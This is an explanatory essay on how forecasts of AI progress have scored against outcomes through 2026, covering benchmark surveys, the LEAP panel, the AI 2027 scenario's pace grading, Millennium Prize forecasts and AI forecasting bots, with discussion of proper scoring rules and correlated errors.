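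### Forecasts of AI in 2025

The people in the next record were far more bullish about AI. In the AI 2025 survey, which Epoch AI later reviewed with two other groups, half of the 421 respondents expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Most had come to the survey through the social media posts and newsletter of AI Digest, an AI information site. They forecast where five benchmarks would stand at the end of 2025:

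| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain as a share of the forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 78% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
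| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 102% |

This is a good result, and much better than predicting no change. However, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. That model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so respondents who answered after the announcement had to predict a rise of 17 points instead of 39.

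Epoch AI also reports the forecasts about AI's wider effects, which were worse. Respondents gave the probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were:

| Rating | Median probability of a rise | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, from low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, from medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
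| Autonomy, from low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |

The average is 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill. A fourth question, on persuasion, couldn't be scored because OpenAI dropped that category.

Revenue was the largest miss. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion, but that explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. Even people with very short timelines could underestimate AI revenue and overestimate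 public concern about AI.

### LEAP's forecasts and what has happened since

LEAP's panelists have mostly expected too little. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and compared some of its forecasts, including his own, with the results up to October 2026:

| Quantity | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
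| METR's time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | About 3 hours (most panelists), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most panelists) | 5.7% |

Four of the five forecasts were for dates that had not yet arrived, which biases a review like this one toward finding forecasts that were too low. The best score on a benchmark can't fall, so once it passes a forecast for the end of the year, that forecast is certainly too low. A forecast that is too high can't be shown to be wrong until the year ends.

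Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives medians for 100 such year-end scores, so that about 50 scores will end up above their medians and about 50 below. If 30 have already passed their medians by September, a reviewer that month will find 30 underestimates and no overestimates. This bias is closely related to the one that comes from judging date forecasts only on the milestones already reached. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high, but a reviewer could not establish that in October.

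The timing of the review can't explain a 62-percentage-point gap on FrontierMath, though. The error looks smaller when measured in time. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, so it reached Todd's 32% at least a year early.

Todd attributes his misses partly to uncertainty about which trend to follow. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast a value halfway between the two trends. That value was a sensible average but an unlikely outcome, as 2034 would be for a crowd split between 2028 and 2040. A distribution with a peak for each trend would have represented his uncertainty better and received a better log score whichever trend continued.

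### Why a pace of progress is not a proper score

The AI Futures Project grades its *AI 2027* scenario by estimating how fast events are unfolding compared with the scenario, where 100% means exactly on pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo put the figure at about 65% in February 2026, and a preliminary update in July raised it to about 75%.

OpenAI's valuation is a rough example of how this works. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, leading companies reach $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI took six months, until October, so it moved at a third of the predicted pace. Its annualised revenue was slightly ahead of pace, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was far behind. The scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%.

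The overall figure depends heavily on how the graders combine such results. Averaging within categories first gave 58–66%, while pooling the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The graders preferred the lower figures. The result for a single measure can also depend on which forecast it is compared with. METR's time horizon grew at 104% of the pace of a central path from the graders' 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace of the curve they had originally published, which contained an error.

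At 65% of the scenario's pace, the rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which takes all of 2027 in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to December 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect somewhat later dates than these because they think growth in computing power and research staff will slow.

But pace isn't a proper score, even for a single date. Pace is the forecast wait divided by the actual wait. Suppose a forecaster thinks a milestone is equally likely to take one, two or four years. Forecasting their true median of two years would give a pace of 200%, 100% or 50%, which averages 117%. To average 100%, they would have to forecast 1.7 years. A forecaster who wanted to look "on pace" would therefore do best to name a date earlier than their true median.

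The pace also doesn't measure how confident each author was. The scenario was close to one author's median and at about the 20% quantile of another's, so a pace of 75% is somewhat slower than the first expected and quite unsurprising for the second. Scoring their forecasts properly would require the distributions they held in April 2025.

### Scoring the Millennium Prize forecasts

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems. Over the next 25 years, people solved only one. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to a second, the Navier–Stokes problem. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean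 code, and that independent mathematicians had used several programs to confirm every step by the next day.

Several groups had forecast when AI would first solve, or help to solve, one of these problems. The LEAP figures below are the experts' medians from the survey Murphy and colleagues analysed, and the 5% comes from Alexander. For comparison, a 50% forecast has a log score of −0.69.

| Forecaster | Probability | Brier score | Log score |
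|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, by 2027 | 10% | 0.81 | −2.30 |
| LEAP experts, by 2030 | 20% | 0.64 | −1.61 |
| LEAP experts, by 2040 | 60% | 0.16 | −0.51 |
| Todd, by December 2027 | 7% | 0.86 | −2.66 |
| Top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026, by the end of 2026 | 5% | 0.90 | −3.00 |

These scores are all poor except the one for 2040. AI researchers did no better. In a December 2024 survey, their median date for AI to solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that one week before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035.

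The low forecasts were reasonable given the historical rate. One of the seven problems was solved in 25 years, which suggests a rate of about 4% per year, or 8% over two years, for people and machines together. Even LEAP's forecast of 10% by 2027 was above that. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the interviewer remarks that one solved problem out of seven is little evidence to forecast from. The superforecaster replies that the question hadn't felt harder than others, but that only the accuracy of people's forecasts would show whether it was.

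The crowd scored better on an earlier Metaculus question. *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, by the users clearthis and Caracoa, asked whether this would happen before July 2025. The crowd gave it a 1% chance, and it didn't happen, so the Brier score was a nearly perfect 0.0001. Anyone judging these forecasters in mid-2025 would have found them excellent. A low probability on a short deadline almost always scores well, but it scores very badly if the event happens in time.

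The crowd seems to have been less surprised by who solved a problem than by when it was solved. Another user, isinlor (2020), asked in *Next Millenium Prize Problem solved by AI* whether AI would be the next to solve one of the problems. In late 2025 the forecast was 38%, much higher than anyone's probability for the following two years.

Whether these forecasts count as settled depends on each question's wording. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Alpöge worked with Claude, and journals take time to publish, so the November proof doesn't settle that question. Its median was December 2033 when 14 people had forecast and December 2035 when 17 had, so neither date deserves much weight. A question about the prize would also stay open,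 because the institute is withholding the $1 million until mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026). LEAP's criterion is easier to meet because it also counts AI that "substantially" assists.

### Many misses or one?

All five Millennium forecasts are about the same event, though in a table they look like four failures and one modest success. LEAP's three probabilities come from one belief about a date. Todd, the panel and the summer forecasters had read much the same news, so when one was too cautious, the others probably were too.

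One surprising event is also weaker evidence than it feels. Suppose that before November 2026 you thought the true chance was equally likely to be 40% or LEAP's 10%. The proof was four times as likely if the chance was 40%, so you would now give the 40% figure an 80% chance of being right. That is a substantial change, but it leaves a one-in-five chance that the panel was right and something unlikely happened.

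The same caution applies to the 2022 tournament. If the four AI outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probability for all four together would be

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 = 0.00003,

or about 1 in 32,000. That would be overwhelming evidence against them. But better language models raised the scores on all three benchmarks, and the Olympiad and MATH both test mathematics. If the four outcomes had been as closely linked as possible, the joint probability could have been as high as 2.3%, or 1 in 43. The truth is somewhere in between, and the published probabilities can't show where.

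Statisticians express this as an effective number of questions. If n questions have equally variable errors and every pair has a correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information about the average error as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, four questions count as 1.6 and twenty count as 1.9. Even a thousand would count as less than two, so adding more benchmarks for the same year soon stops helping. Metaculus's simulation of its 64 questions assumed that they resolved independently. With shared causes, luck could have moved the score further in either direction.

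Results from more years are better evidence of how forecasters err than results from more benchmarks. Forecasters underestimated benchmark progress in Steinhardt's experiment, in the 2022 tournament and again in LEAP, and by 2025 they had seen the earlier misses and could have corrected for them. A single burst of progress can't easily explain all three underestimates. However, the benchmark forecasts in the AI 2025 survey were close on average, and Prieto found that forecasters overestimated computing power and research papers. The record supports the conclusion that most panels have underestimated benchmark progress, but not applying the same correction to every forecast about AI.

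### AI forecasters on ordinary questions

AI systems now provide forecasts of their own, and on ordinary questions they have improved very quickly. In its FutureEval tournaments, Metaculus compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten people it calls Pros, who have excellent records on the site. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability for the outcome divided by the Pros'. Zero is a tie:

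| Tournament | Bots' average score against Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the outcome 18% less probability than the Pros did. At −0.26, the difference is about 0.3%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that this smaller gap is far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935), although four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot. Combining all 274 bots produced a worse score of −12.08.

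The Forecasting Research Institute found much the same on ForecastBench. Its *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably done so, four months ahead of the central estimate.

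The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with answers to newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this measures AI systems against human performance at a single point in the past. The objection is fair, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and so has an interest in the result. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Live contests between people and machines don't have this problem. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) notes that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup in August.

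The questions in these contests are mostly short-term. One example in Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results* is how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, and all the spring questions resolved within five months. Two thirds of the yes-or-no questions resolved "no". Metaculus prompts its own bots with the advice that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly.

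That advice is good for most subjects, and it fits the success of the no-change rule in the 2022 tournament, but it is bad for a benchmark that goes from 40% to 94% in nine months. This may be why AI forecasters, as Alexander reports, have underestimated AI progress just as the best human forecasters have. Alexander adds that some experts don't think there is a special problem with AI questions. Either way, a high rank on ForecastBench is weak evidence that a system's date for AGI is a good forecast.

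### Short-run scores and long-run views

The Forecasting Research Institute compared the short-run accuracy of participants in the 2022 tournament, measured on the 38 resolved questions, with the probabilities they gave to various catastrophes by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

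Forecasting skill may still be relevant to the long run. With 169 people, a correlation must be at least about 0.15 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the tournament could miss a weaker one. A short record is also a poor measure of skill. If only a quarter of the variation in people's scores came from lasting differences in skill, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk views would show up as about 0.15, which the tournament could easily miss. The participants were also all fairly good forecasters, and this narrower range of skill makes a correlation harder to detect.

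In the AI 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030 scored slightly worse than those who expected it later, but the difference was not significant. Epoch AI points out that two people can agree about next year's benchmark results and still disagree by decades about AGI, if one of them thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of useful work. A year of results can't settle that disagreement, because both people predicted them equally well.

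Evidence on whether forecasts are less accurate at longer horizons extends only a few years out. Prieto's analysis for Open Philanthropy found no sign that the Metaculus Prediction was worse on questions that resolved about two years after closing than on those that resolved within one. But the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval for the change in log score of −0.002 to 0.002 per unit of time. If the unit is a day, as seems likely, the lower end would be a loss of 0.73 per year, as large as the forecast's average lead over a flat forecast.

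The first scored forecasts about AGI itself may come from the tournament's next set of questions. One of them is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The median superforecaster gave this a 1% chance and the median AI expert 9%, though only five AI experts answered, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the timelines with the Forecasting Research Institute. For an "advanced AI" that could, among other things, pass a two-hour Turing test, the superforecasters' median date was 2060 and the AI experts' was 2046.

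If Bostrom affirms it, the experts' log score will be better by ln 9, or 2.2. If he doesn't, the superforecasters' will be better by 0.08. A "no" in 2030 would therefore be almost no evidence about which group to trust on 2046 or 2060.
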